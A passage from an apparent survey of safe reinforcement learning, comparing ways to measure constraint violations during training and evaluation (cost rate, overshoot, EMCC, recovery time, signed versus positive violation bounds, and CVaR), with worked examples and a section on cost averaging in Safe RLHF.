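Testing only the final policy leaves out harm done during training. In one experiment on the hardest level of CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with plain PPO, which ignores cost, for half of the training steps, then continued training the same network with a safe algorithm. On a task where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazards, this worked better than using the safe algorithm from the start. The comparison covers only the final policies, so it doesn't count how often the robot stepped into hazards during the PPO phase.

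The omission does no harm in a simulator, but if the same method were used to train a physical robot, every fall could damage it. Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that more training would move into the real world, because simulators would not be accurate enough for tasks that involve people or very complex systems. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* that the expense of repeated robot failures during training holds back the use of reinforcement learning. The more recent *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* still identifies unsafe exploration during training as the obstacle to using reinforcement learning in safety-critical settings.

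Cost during training has to be measured even for algorithms designed never to exceed the budget. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf describe C-TRPO, which limits each update to a region that contains only safe policies. They say this guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran C-TRPO with a budget of 25. Over the last 100 epochs (rounds of collecting data and updating the policy), its average cost was between 28 and 35 on three of the four navigation tasks.

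### Cost rate

In 2019 there was no agreed way to compare harm during training. Some researchers looked at the learning curves and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others counted how many times the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting, and they wanted the count to cover all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test episodes. Their measure is:

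cost rate = sum of all costs in training / number of training steps

Safety Gym measures harm during training as the share of training steps that were unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that this choice was "potentially controversial". They preferred it to total cost because they found a rate more intuitive and because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also objected that counting only the cost above the budget ignores the risk from harm below it.

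They also liked the simple link between the cost rate and the budget. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the average episodic cost over the whole of training, so the average training episode was within budget if:

cost rate × average episode length ≤ d

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the cost rate has to be 0.025 or less.

Ray and colleagues conceded that the cost rate has two weaknesses. Because it averages over all of training, a very long run can obscure harm done early on. A run whose cost swings wildly can also have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is preferable. Their ranking rule partly avoids the first weakness by comparing cost rates only between agents that trained for the same number of steps.

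That rule, however, gives an algorithm no credit for needing fewer steps. Suppose two algorithms both have a cost rate of 0.02, but one learns the task in a million steps and the other needs ten million. The first takes 20,000 unsafe steps and the second takes 200,000. Yu and colleagues therefore use the total number of violations in training as their main criterion. In their tests on four control tasks, the model-based algorithms had fewer violations than the others. These algorithms learn a model of the environment and train in it, so they need fewer steps in the real environment. One of them, MBPO, ignores safety, so part of its low count came from learning quickly. The cost rate does not show this benefit, which matters to someone who has to repair the robot.

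### Cost above the budget

Despite the objection from 2019, Tomilin and colleagues measure only the cost above the budget. Their cumulative violation, here called average overshoot, is:

average overshoot = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0), divided by d

C(t) is the agent's average episodic cost after t training steps. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the budget, averaged over the whole of training, was half the budget. Periods within the budget count as zero. (Theoretical papers often add up the excess over episodes instead of averaging it.)

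Two invented training runs each have 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Run X has a cost of 100 in each of its first 100 episodes and 0 in the rest. Run Y has a cost of 10 in every episode. Both have a total cost of 10,000 over a million steps, so both have a cost rate of 0.01. Run X exceeds the budget by 75 in a tenth of its episodes, so its average overshoot as a fraction of the budget is 0.1 × 75 / 25 = 0.3. Run Y never exceeds the budget, so its overshoot is 0.

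The table adds two variations: run X continued for another 1,000 safe episodes, and a run Z that stays just within the budget.

| Run | Total cost | Cost rate | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 100 for 100 episodes, then 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Y: 10 throughout | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| X, continued for 1,000 more episodes | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Z: 24 throughout | 24,000 | 0.024 | 0 |

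Continuing run X halves its cost rate without undoing any of the harm, as Ray and colleagues feared. It also halves the overshoot, because that is also averaged over training, but leaves the total cost unchanged.

Run Z takes more than twice as many unsafe steps as run X but has no overshoot, so it ranks as safer by that metric. This ranking is sensible if harm within the budget is tolerable. If every unsafe step matters, run Z is worse, and the cost rate ranks the two correctly.

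Overshoot detects instability that the cost rate misses, but only if the swings in cost cross the budget. A run that alternates between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a run with a steady cost of 25, but its average overshoot is 0.5, while the steady run's is 0. A run that alternates between 0 and 20 has zero overshoot, as does a run with a steady cost of 10.

The result also depends on how often the software records the cost. CRAX logs it every million training steps, and run X lasts exactly a million. If the logged figure averaged all the episodes since the previous entry, run X would appear as a single point with a cost of 10 and an overshoot of 0. Actual CRAX runs last 500 million steps, so the loss of detail matters less, but averaging could still hide a short burst of harm.

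### Learning fast and overshooting

Tomilin and colleagues pair the overshoot with reward efficiency, which measures how early an agent becomes good at its task. It is the agent's average return over all of training, divided by the best final return that any of the compared safe algorithms achieved on that task. If that best return is 100, an agent whose return climbs steadily from 0 to 100 scores 0.5, while one that quickly reaches 70 and stays there scores almost 0.7, despite its worse final policy. The score is relative, so adding a safe algorithm with a higher best final return to the comparison lowers the other algorithms' scores.

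They computed both measures for four algorithms on the easiest level of each of CRAX's eight tasks, with ten seeds each. P3O had the highest mean efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian, and it learned faster than both on five tasks. P3O also overshot the most on all but one (Point Circle) of the six tasks where any algorithm overshot.

P3O's settings may explain this. Its penalty on cost starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% per update while the agent is over budget, so it takes 49 increases to reach 1, and the agent nearly ignores cost early in training. A Lagrangian weight starts at zero but rises in proportion to the excess cost, so it can grow much faster when the excess is large. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

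On Humanoid Velocity, where a human-shaped robot has to run without speeding, all four algorithms finished within the budget of 25, with final costs between 3 and 19. Those final costs don't show that all except FOCOPS had exceeded the budget during training. P3O finished at 19.3, but its average overshoot was more than 1, meaning that its excess cost averaged more than the entire budget over 500 million steps. Episodes there last at most 2,000 steps, so training took at least 250,000 episodes, and an average run accumulated at least 6.25 million units of cost above the budget.

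FOCOPS stayed within the budget on that task partly because it hardly learned to run. Its final return was 228, while the other three had returns between 1,626 and 2,443. An agent that attempts little scores well on overshoot, just as it does on violation rate.

A score of zero can also reflect an easy budget. The two tasks without any overshoot were Humanoid Height, where the robot has to stay below a low ceiling, and Walker Pathway, the path with hazards. Even plain PPO finished within the budget on both, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, so the zeros aren't evidence that the safe algorithms were careful. On Point Push and Point Circle, however, every algorithm noticeably exceeded the budget. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to algorithms having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before they can avoid it.

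PPO-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian differ more clearly in overshoot than in their final scores. PID-Lagrangian uses a feedback controller to reduce overshoot, and it overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method overshot.

### How long does a violation last?

Cost rate and overshoot both add up costs without regard to their order. An episode with 150 unsafe steps in one unbroken stretch counts the same as an episode with 15 stretches of 10. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stretch is worse, and they propose a measure of duration, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It takes five steps to compute:

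1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the largest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
4. Keep only the highest of the rollout values. The published results keep the top 10%.
5. Average the values that remain.

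In the example above, the episode with one 150-step stretch in 1,000 steps scores 0.15, and the episode with many short stretches scores 0.01. If nine rollouts score 0.05 and a tenth scores 0.3, the plain average is 0.075. The top 10% is the tenth rollout alone, so the EMCC is 0.3. The published figure therefore describes the longest violations in the worst rollouts, despite the word "expected" in its name.

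Eckel and colleagues give two reasons for caring about how long violations last. First, they consider a prolonged violation more harmful than a few occasional ones. This is reasonable for heat, speed or radiation, but much less so for collisions, where all the damage may happen in a single step. Second, they say an agent learns more from brief crossings of the safety boundary than from long stays on the wrong side. This may be true, but it concerns the quality of exploration rather than harm, and a low EMCC could reflect either better exploration or less harm.

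Their most striking result comes from PointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task that rewards a robot for driving in a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The budget is 25, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

| Measure | TRPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Final cost | 74.7 | 182.4 | 13.2 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
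| EMCC, middle third | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian and more than twice the final cost, but a much lower EMCC from the middle of training onwards. Its robot probably left and re-entered the safe area on every lap, so its many unsafe steps came in short stretches. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely.

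There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Both final policies were far over the budget, and three seeds are few. In the last third of training, SAC-Lagrangian even scored better than CPO, although CPO's cost rate was less than a sixth as high and CPO was the only one of the three agents to finish within budget. Because the measure can rank an agent with a final cost of 182 above one with a final cost of 13, it should be reported with another measure.

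The comparison is also uneven because a TRPO-Lagrangian rollout on this task contained 20 episodes and a SAC-Lagrangian rollout only one, and the largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. For example, two agents might behave identically, with a longest unsafe stretch that covers 0.6 of the episode in one episode out of every 20 and 0.1 in the other 19. If the first agent's rollouts have 20 episodes, every rollout has a value of 0.6, and so the EMCC is 0.6. If the second agent's rollouts have one episode, only 5% of the values are 0.6. The top 10% is then half 0.6 and half 0.1, and the EMCC is 0.35. This effect may explain some of the gap between 0.58 and 0.21.

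A less publicised pair of results supports the measure better. Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a small test world where an agent starts outside a circular forbidden zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a variant of SAC-Lagrangian that constrains the costliest outcomes instead of the mean, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's rollouts contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, so the uneven batches put CPO at a disadvantage, yet it still had the lower score. The difference in duration is therefore more likely to be real, although it again rests on three seeds. WCSAC did better on final cost, with 0.01 against CPO's 8.3 and a budget of 5.

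A low EMCC can also mean that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. On an easier level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian took a short route through the forbidden zone. Its EMCC in the last third was 0.22, or about 11 steps of a 50-step episode, the lowest of the five algorithms tested. But its cost rate, 0.24, was the highest, and its final cost of 9.4 was nearly double the budget. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the EMCC together with the cost curve. If the EMCC is low and stable while the cost stays flat above the limit, the agent has probably converged on an unsafe policy.

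### When episodes end early

Summed cost has a further weakness in tasks where a robot can fall over. A fall usually ends the episode, so an agent that falls early has less time to do anything unsafe. If one robot falls after 25 steps, 20 of them unsafe, and another walks for 1,000 steps, 30 of them unsafe, then only the first robot is feasible under a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

However, training usually lasts for a fixed number of steps, and the robot starts again after each fall. In a million steps, the robot that falls goes through 40,000 episodes and takes 800,000 unsafe steps, while the robot that keeps walking takes 30,000. The cost rates, 0.8 and 0.03, reflect this difference. The budget condition proposed by Ray and colleagues does not, because it limits the cost per episode, and the falling robot's episodes last only 25 steps. Its cost per episode is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which is within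 the budget.

Eckel and colleagues found an example of this in a task where a one-legged robot has to hop without going too fast. In the first third of training, the cost curve of TRPO-Lagrangian was consistently below that of SAC-LB, which replaces the Lagrangian weight with a penalty that grows near the limit. This made TRPO-Lagrangian look safer, but TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter. By EMCC, which divides by episode length, SAC-LB was safer, with a score of 0.76 compared with 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

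This example supports the general point better than it supports EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per rollout and SAC-LB collected one, which could account for a gap of 0.09. The ranking also reversed later in training. In the last third, EMCC was 0.24 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.90 for SAC-LB, and their cost rates over all of training were 0.17 and 0.73. Judging by the first third alone would have favored SAC-LB, which did far more harm overall. Another drawback is that dividing by episode length gives 8 unsafe steps in a 10-step episode the same score as 800 in a 1,000-step episode.

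A designer can deal with falls more directly by assigning them a cost. In CRAX's Walker Pathway task, a fall adds its own cost, so an agent can no longer avoid further cost without penalty by falling and ending the episode. The cost formulas for the other tasks in which a robot can lose its balance have no such term.

Yu and colleagues use early termination differently. They generally end a training episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint, but let evaluation episodes continue. A robot that would have spent 300 steps in a hazard therefore adds 1 to the training count but 300 to the evaluation count. Their training total is a number of failed episodes, which is the natural unit if each failure means a crash and a repair. But readers cannot compare it with a count of unsafe steps from Safety Gym, even when the robot and the hazards look the same.

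### How quickly does the agent recover?

A Lagrangian method reacts to a violation with a delay, because it has to raise its weight on cost before the policy changes. Belouadah and colleagues designed their algorithm, CSPO, to shorten that delay by adding an extra correction whenever the agent is over budget. To test it, they introduced three measures, all based on the average cost and return in each epoch:

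- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeded the budget, counted only after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

Violation frequency starts counting late, which is a serious limitation for measuring harm during training. The runs lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each, and the measure ignores the first 150 epochs, or 3 million of the 10 million steps. Eckel and colleagues found that the longest violations of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO typically came early in training. Run X from the earlier example would have a violation frequency of zero, since all its unsafe episodes fall in the first tenth of the run. The measure is better suited to checking whether an agent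 stays within budget once it has had time to learn.

Time to safety adds information that a count of violations lacks. The table gives results for a four-legged robot (Ant) and a human-shaped robot (Humanoid), each running under a speed limit. CUP is an earlier method that projects each update back towards the constraint.

| Task | Algorithm | Violations | Time to safety (epochs) | Reward preservation |
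|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | CSPO | 122.6 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 122.0 | 14.0 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 101.0 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | CUP | 36.0 | 6.3 | 1.06 |

On Ant, the two algorithms had nearly the same number of violations, but PPO-Lagrangian took nearly three times as long to recover, about 280,000 steps against 100,000. On Humanoid, CUP had about a third as many violations as CSPO but took longer to end each one, so which algorithm was safer depends on the measure used.

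The violations in the table must be epochs over budget, not separate incidents, because 122 incidents of 14 epochs each would take more than 1,700 epochs. Dividing the violations by the recovery time gives a rough number of incidents on Ant, about 24 for CSPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. By this estimate, CSPO crossed the limit more often but recovered sooner. The estimate assumes that both figures cover the same part of training, which may not be true. On a swimming task, FOCOPS had an average recovery time of 77.5 epochs but only 50.3 epochs over budget, which is impossible if both figures cover the same epochs.

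The average overshoot measures how far the cost rose above the limit. This information is missing from the recovery time and from violation rates such as the frequency, so the two kinds of measure work best together.

Reward preservation is meant to identify algorithms that regain safety by sacrificing task performance. On a hopping task, PPO-Lagrangian kept only 82% of its return through a recovery, while CSPO kept all of it. But the ratio is meaningful only when returns are well above zero. If an agent's return falls from −1 to −2, its reward preservation is 2, as if the return had doubled. This is a problem for the task where a car-like robot presses buttons, because the algorithms' final returns ranged from about −1.4 to 1.1.

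## Can safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones?

Theoretical papers on safe reinforcement learning prove upper bounds on the total violation of the cost budget during training. In many of these papers, an episode below the budget reduces the total, so an algorithm can have a small bound and still exceed the budget in half of its episodes.

### Two ways to add up violations

In the usual setup, the agent trains for K episodes. Before episode k it chooses a policy, runs it once and uses the results to choose the next one. Let r_k and c_k be that policy's expected return and expected episodic cost, and let r* be the expected return of the best feasible policy. Theorists score the agent by its regret, which is the return it loses by not using the best feasible policy from the start, and by its total violation, which has two versions:

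regret = sum of (r* − r_k)

signed violation = sum of (c_k − d)

positive violation = sum of max(0, c_k − d)

Suppose the budget is 25 and a learner alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 50 and one with an expected cost of 0. Each unsafe episode adds 25 to the signed violation and each safe one subtracts 25, so the total is 0 after any even number of episodes. The positive violation counts only the unsafe episodes, so it grows by an average of 12.5 per episode.

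| Episodes | Episodes over budget | Signed violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 125,000 |

Safe episodes can also offset harm from much earlier. Run X from the previous section had a cost of 100 in each of its first 100 episodes and 0 afterwards. Its signed violation rises to 7,500, returns to 0 after another 300 episodes and ends at −15,000, while its positive violation stays at 7,500.

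*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) defined both versions and named the problem "error cancellations". *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the signed totals weak regret and the positive totals strong regret, for both reward and cost. Losses of return can cancel too, because an unsafe policy can earn more than r*. Papers from 2026 also call the positive version "strong violation", "hard constraint violation" or "cancellation-free violation".

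A violation formula can contain a maximum and still let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, if the maximum is outside the sum. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines violation this way, as max(0, sum of (c_k − d)), and proves that one of its algorithms keeps this quantity below a constant, however long training lasts. The alternating learner does too, since its total never exceeds 25. The paper's other algorithm has a much stronger guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode. But it has to start with a policy known to be strictly safe, meaning that the policy's expected cost is below the budget by some margin.

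### Why Lagrangian methods swing around the budget

The alternating learner may look contrived, but a simple Lagrangian method can behave in exactly this way. After each episode, the method updates its weight w on cost with a step size η:

new w = max(0, w + η × (c_k − d))

Suppose the agent has only two policies. The cautious one has an expected return of 10 and a cost of 0, and the bold one has a return of 21 and a cost of 50. The agent picks whichever has the higher return after subtracting w times the cost, so it picks the bold policy as long as w is below 0.22. Let w start at 0 and η be 0.01. In the first episode the agent picks the bold policy, which is 25 over budget, and w rises to 0.25. In the second it picks the cautious policy, which is 25 under budget, and w falls back to 0. The agent keeps alternating between the two policies forever.

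A smaller step size doesn't help. With η at 0.001, the agent picks the bold policy nine times in a row and then alternates as before. Practical methods adjust the policy gradually instead of jumping between two options, but they can still oscillate. In simulations of these methods, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that the step size affected how fast the cost oscillated but not the size of the oscillations.

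The best feasible policy in this example is to toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between the bold and cautious policies. Its expected cost is 25 and its expected return is 15.5. The alternating learner never uses this policy, but drawing at random from all the policies it has used is equivalent. Theorists call this random draw the mixture policy, or the average policy, and earlier bounds for Lagrangian methods covered only this average. Measured against r* = 15.5, the alternating learner has zero signed regret and zero signed violation, although it is unsafe in every second episode.

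The update rule also explains why proofs about these methods tend to produce signed bounds. Each update adds η × (c_k − d) to the weight, and taking the maximum can only raise the result. If w starts at 0 and has no upper cap, it is always at least η times the signed violation so far. Proving that w never exceeds a limit W therefore proves that the signed violation never exceeds W/η. In the example, w never exceeds 0.25, so the signed violation is at most 0.25/0.01 = 25. The same argument doesn't limit the positive violation, because safe episodes lower the weight.

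### Bounds without cancellation

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode to find the best policy that meets the constraint under an optimistic estimate of the environment. They proved that the positive violation of these two algorithms grows no faster than the square root of K, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The other two algorithms are Lagrangian, and they could prove a square-root bound only on the signed violation for these. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better. This matters in practice because linear programs take a lot of computation when there are many states, and most deep reinforcement learning methods for constrained problems are Lagrangian.

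A square-root bound means the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. If the total is proportional to √K, training for four times as many episodes halves the average.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first partial answer. Its algorithm adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian method, which stops the policies from oscillating, and achieves a square-root bound on both positive regret and positive violation. However, the algorithm needs to know a strictly safe policy and that policy's safety margin, and it spends the first phase of training repeating the policy to learn about the environment. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues consider this realistic in many applications. For a racing car that must stay on the track, the known policy could be to drive very slowly.

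The 2024 paper removed the need for a known safe policy and assumed only that one exists. Its algorithm gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and shrinks the weight on cost slightly at every update. Both changes damp the swings, so the policies themselves approach the best feasible policy. But the bound is much weaker, because positive regret and positive violation can both grow as fast as K^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

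Even so, a bound of this kind limits how often the agent can be seriously unsafe. If n episodes each exceed the budget by at least ε, the positive violation is at least n × ε. With a positive violation of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, at most 200 episodes, or 2%, can be 5 or more over budget. If the positive violation grows more slowly than K, this share shrinks to zero as training continues, whatever ε is. Smaller violations can remain common, since all 10,000 episodes could be 0.1 over budget. Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can deal with these by aiming slightly below the true budget.

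They also compared their algorithm with the plain Lagrangian version in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where reward and safety conflicted. The plain version did better on the signed totals. Its signed regret for reward could fall below zero because its unsafe policies earned more than any safe policy could. The new version did better on the positive totals because its swings died down, while the plain version kept exceeding the budget throughout training. They chose the step sizes by experiment because the ones in the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

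### Newer bounds and their assumptions

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin to the damped method. In episode k, its algorithm, FlexDOME, aims below the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/6). The errors from learning shrink at least as fast, so the margin eventually covers them and the policies stop exceeding the budget. The positive violation is therefore constant apart from logarithmic factors. The margin also reduces the agent's return in every episode. Adding up k^(−1/6) over K episodes gives a total proportional to K^(5/6), which is the rate in the paper's bound on positive regret.

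A constant can still be enormous, because the proof allows for the largest possible violation in every early episode until the margin has become small enough. The formula for the number of such episodes includes the ninth power of the episode length, a factor of 10^27 for episodes of 1,000 steps. Real violations may be far smaller. In tests with five-step episodes, FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero while those of two other methods kept growing. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 in these tests because the theoretical margin was too cautious, so the results support the idea behind the algorithm but don't test the version that the theorem covers.

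Many of the bounds assume that a strictly safe policy exists, and they get worse as the largest available margin shrinks. Two papers from 2026 drop this assumption and need only a policy that meets the budget:

- Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, prove a square-root bound on positive violation when the costs come from a fixed distribution. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. If costs may do so too, their bound covers only the signed violation.
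- Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, prove a square-root bound on positive violation even when rewards and costs both change arbitrarily. But the agent gets to see the full reward and cost functions after each episode, including for actions it did not take. Both functions and the environment's behaviour must also be linear in features that the agent knows.

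An agent that starts with a known strictly safe policy can aim for zero violation from the first episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies how much return the agent loses by doing so. Let a policy's margin be the amount by which its cost falls below the budget, with m the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin any policy can achieve. If the budget is 25, the known policy's cost is 20 and the safest possible policy's cost is 5, then m is 5 and ρ is 20. The paper's algorithm first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, staying within budget throughout, and then uses it as the new safe policy. Its regret over K episodes grows like √K/ρ + 1/(mρ), and the paper proves that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better by more than logarithmic factors. A very small initial margin therefore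 causes a large one-off loss of return but does not slow later learning.

The table compares these results, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The third column shows how many times longer training must run to halve the average positive violation per episode.

| Source | Positive violation | Factor | Regret | Safe policy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | 4 | √K, positive | One within budget exists |
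| Müller and colleagues (2023) | √K | 4 | √K, positive | The agent knows a strictly safe one |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^0.93 | about 20,000 | K^0.93, positive | A strictly safe one exists |
| Zuo and colleagues | near-constant | about 2 | K^(5/6), positive | A strictly safe one exists |
| Stradi and colleagues, fixed cost distribution | √K | 4 | √K, signed | One within budget exists |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | √K | 4 | √K, signed | One within budget exists |
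| Zuo and Stradi | 0 | none needed | √K, signed | The agent knows a strictly safe one |

None of these guarantees covers the neural networks trained in Safety Gym. Most apply to environments with finitely many states that the agent can visit repeatedly, and Yu and colleagues (2026) handle large environments only under their linear assumptions.

### A policy within budget can have episodes over it

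All the violation bounds in the table limit expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget. The agent that tosses a coin between the bold and cautious policies has an expected cost exactly on budget in every episode, so its positive violation is 0, a perfect score. But if the bold policy always costs 50, about half of the episodes cost 50, just as they do for the alternating learner. The two learners do the same amount of harm, even though the alternating learner has the largest positive violation possible in this example with a signed violation of zero.

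Some algorithms with zero violation rely on such coin tosses. Zuo and Stradi build on a method that chooses at random, before each episode, between a known safe policy and a new policy whose cost is still uncertain. Suppose the budget is 25, the safe policy costs at most 10 and the new one might cost as much as 55. The method runs the safe policy with probability (55 − 25)/(55 − 10) = 2/3. The expected cost is at most 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 55 = 25, so the episode counts as safe, although one time in three the agent runs a policy that might cost more than twice the budget. If each unit of cost is an injury, the random choice does not prevent any injuries in the episodes where the agent runs the new policy.

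### Averaging over conditions and prompts

Costs can also cancel between the conditions an agent faces. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, studied a supervisor that picks one of several ready-made controllers based on current conditions, such as a drone's payload or the weather forecast for a building. Their method recalculates the weight on cost each round from its current estimates, so slack from earlier rounds can't reduce it. In their tests, positive violation was six to nine times lower than with methods whose weights accumulate over time. But they define a round's cost as an average over all conditions, so a policy can still be over budget with heavy payloads if it is under budget with light ones. They therefore give a second version that applies the budget to each condition separately and has bounds that grow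 at the same rate.

The same problem arises in training language models, where the conditions are the users' prompts. Safe RLHF trains a model to give helpful responses while keeping its average harmfulness score, taken over all prompts and responses, below a limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that very safe responses can then make up for harmful ones, which they call "safety compensation". In their example, the limit is 0 and a model's responses to two prompts have harmfulness scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second response is unsafe.

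They also found this in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the averaged constraint did not make it safer. Their own method, RePO, replaces each response's cost with max(0, cost) before averaging, so the two responses above would average 2.5 and the model would still incur a penalty. With this change, the number of unsafe responses fell.

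The table shows their final results for two models. A separate language model, GPT-4, also judged responses to a different set of prompts.

| Model | Method | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Responses GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
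| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF easily met the constraint on average cost, yet almost a quarter of its responses were over the limit. This is good evidence that unsafe responses can go undetected when costs are averaged. The evidence is weaker that RePO improves safety only by stopping safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. RePO may also reduce costs more strongly in general, since its weight on cost can never fall during training and its average costs are lower too.

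A later method, from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), takes the maximum after averaging, so it penalises a model only when its average cost exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two responses with costs of 0 and 0.9 would average 0.45 and receive no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, but argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst response the model could give.

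## How bad are the worst episodes when the average is within budget?

Safe episodes can also offset unsafe ones in the average when a finished policy is tested. Policy B from the three-policy example has the lowest mean cost despite one episode with 150 unsafe steps. Some researchers therefore use two measures from finance, value at risk and conditional value at risk, which describe only the episodes with the highest cost.

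### Two measures of the tail

Both measures need a level α, the share of episodes that counts as the tail. At a level of 0.1, the value at risk (VaR) is the cost at the edge of the costliest 10% of episodes, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that 10%. If F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed, then:

VaR = F⁻¹(1 − α)

CVaR = (1/α) × integral of F⁻¹(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

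At a level of 1, CVaR is simply the mean. As the level approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest cost the policy can incur.

Tetteh and Fleming use a level of 0.1 and estimate this worst-tenth cost by running 100 test episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this cost is within the budget. If 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the worst-tenth cost is 100.

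The three example policies ran for only ten episodes each, so the worst tenth is the single costliest episode.

| Policy | Mean cost | Value at risk | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 26 | 26 | 26 |

B has the lowest mean cost but by far the worst tail, and only A is tail-safe with a budget of 25. B's value at risk is 0 because 90% of its episodes have zero cost, and it would still be 0 if the bad episode had a cost of 1,000. CVaR would reflect that increase, which is a good reason to prefer it.

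The exact definition of CVaR matters when many episodes have the same cost. Eckel and colleagues, like several other researchers, define it as the average over all episodes at or above the value at risk. B's value at risk is 0, and every episode costs at least that much, so this definition gives the mean, 15. The integral gives 150, as does averaging the costliest tenth of episodes.

A tail-safe policy exceeds the budget in fewer than ten of the 100 test episodes, because if ten or more went over, the average of the ten costliest would too. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that a mean within budget limits the CVaR only to the budget divided by the level, plus an allowance for estimation error. With a budget of 25 and a level of 0.1, the costliest tenth of a feasible policy's episodes can average as much as 250.

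### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming published costs in the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms that constrain mean cost. The study covers nine combinations of algorithm and task. The Point robot had to reach goals at two levels of difficulty (PointGoal1 and PointGoal2) or press buttons (PointButton1). Each run had a million training steps and 100 test episodes, with a cost budget of 25.

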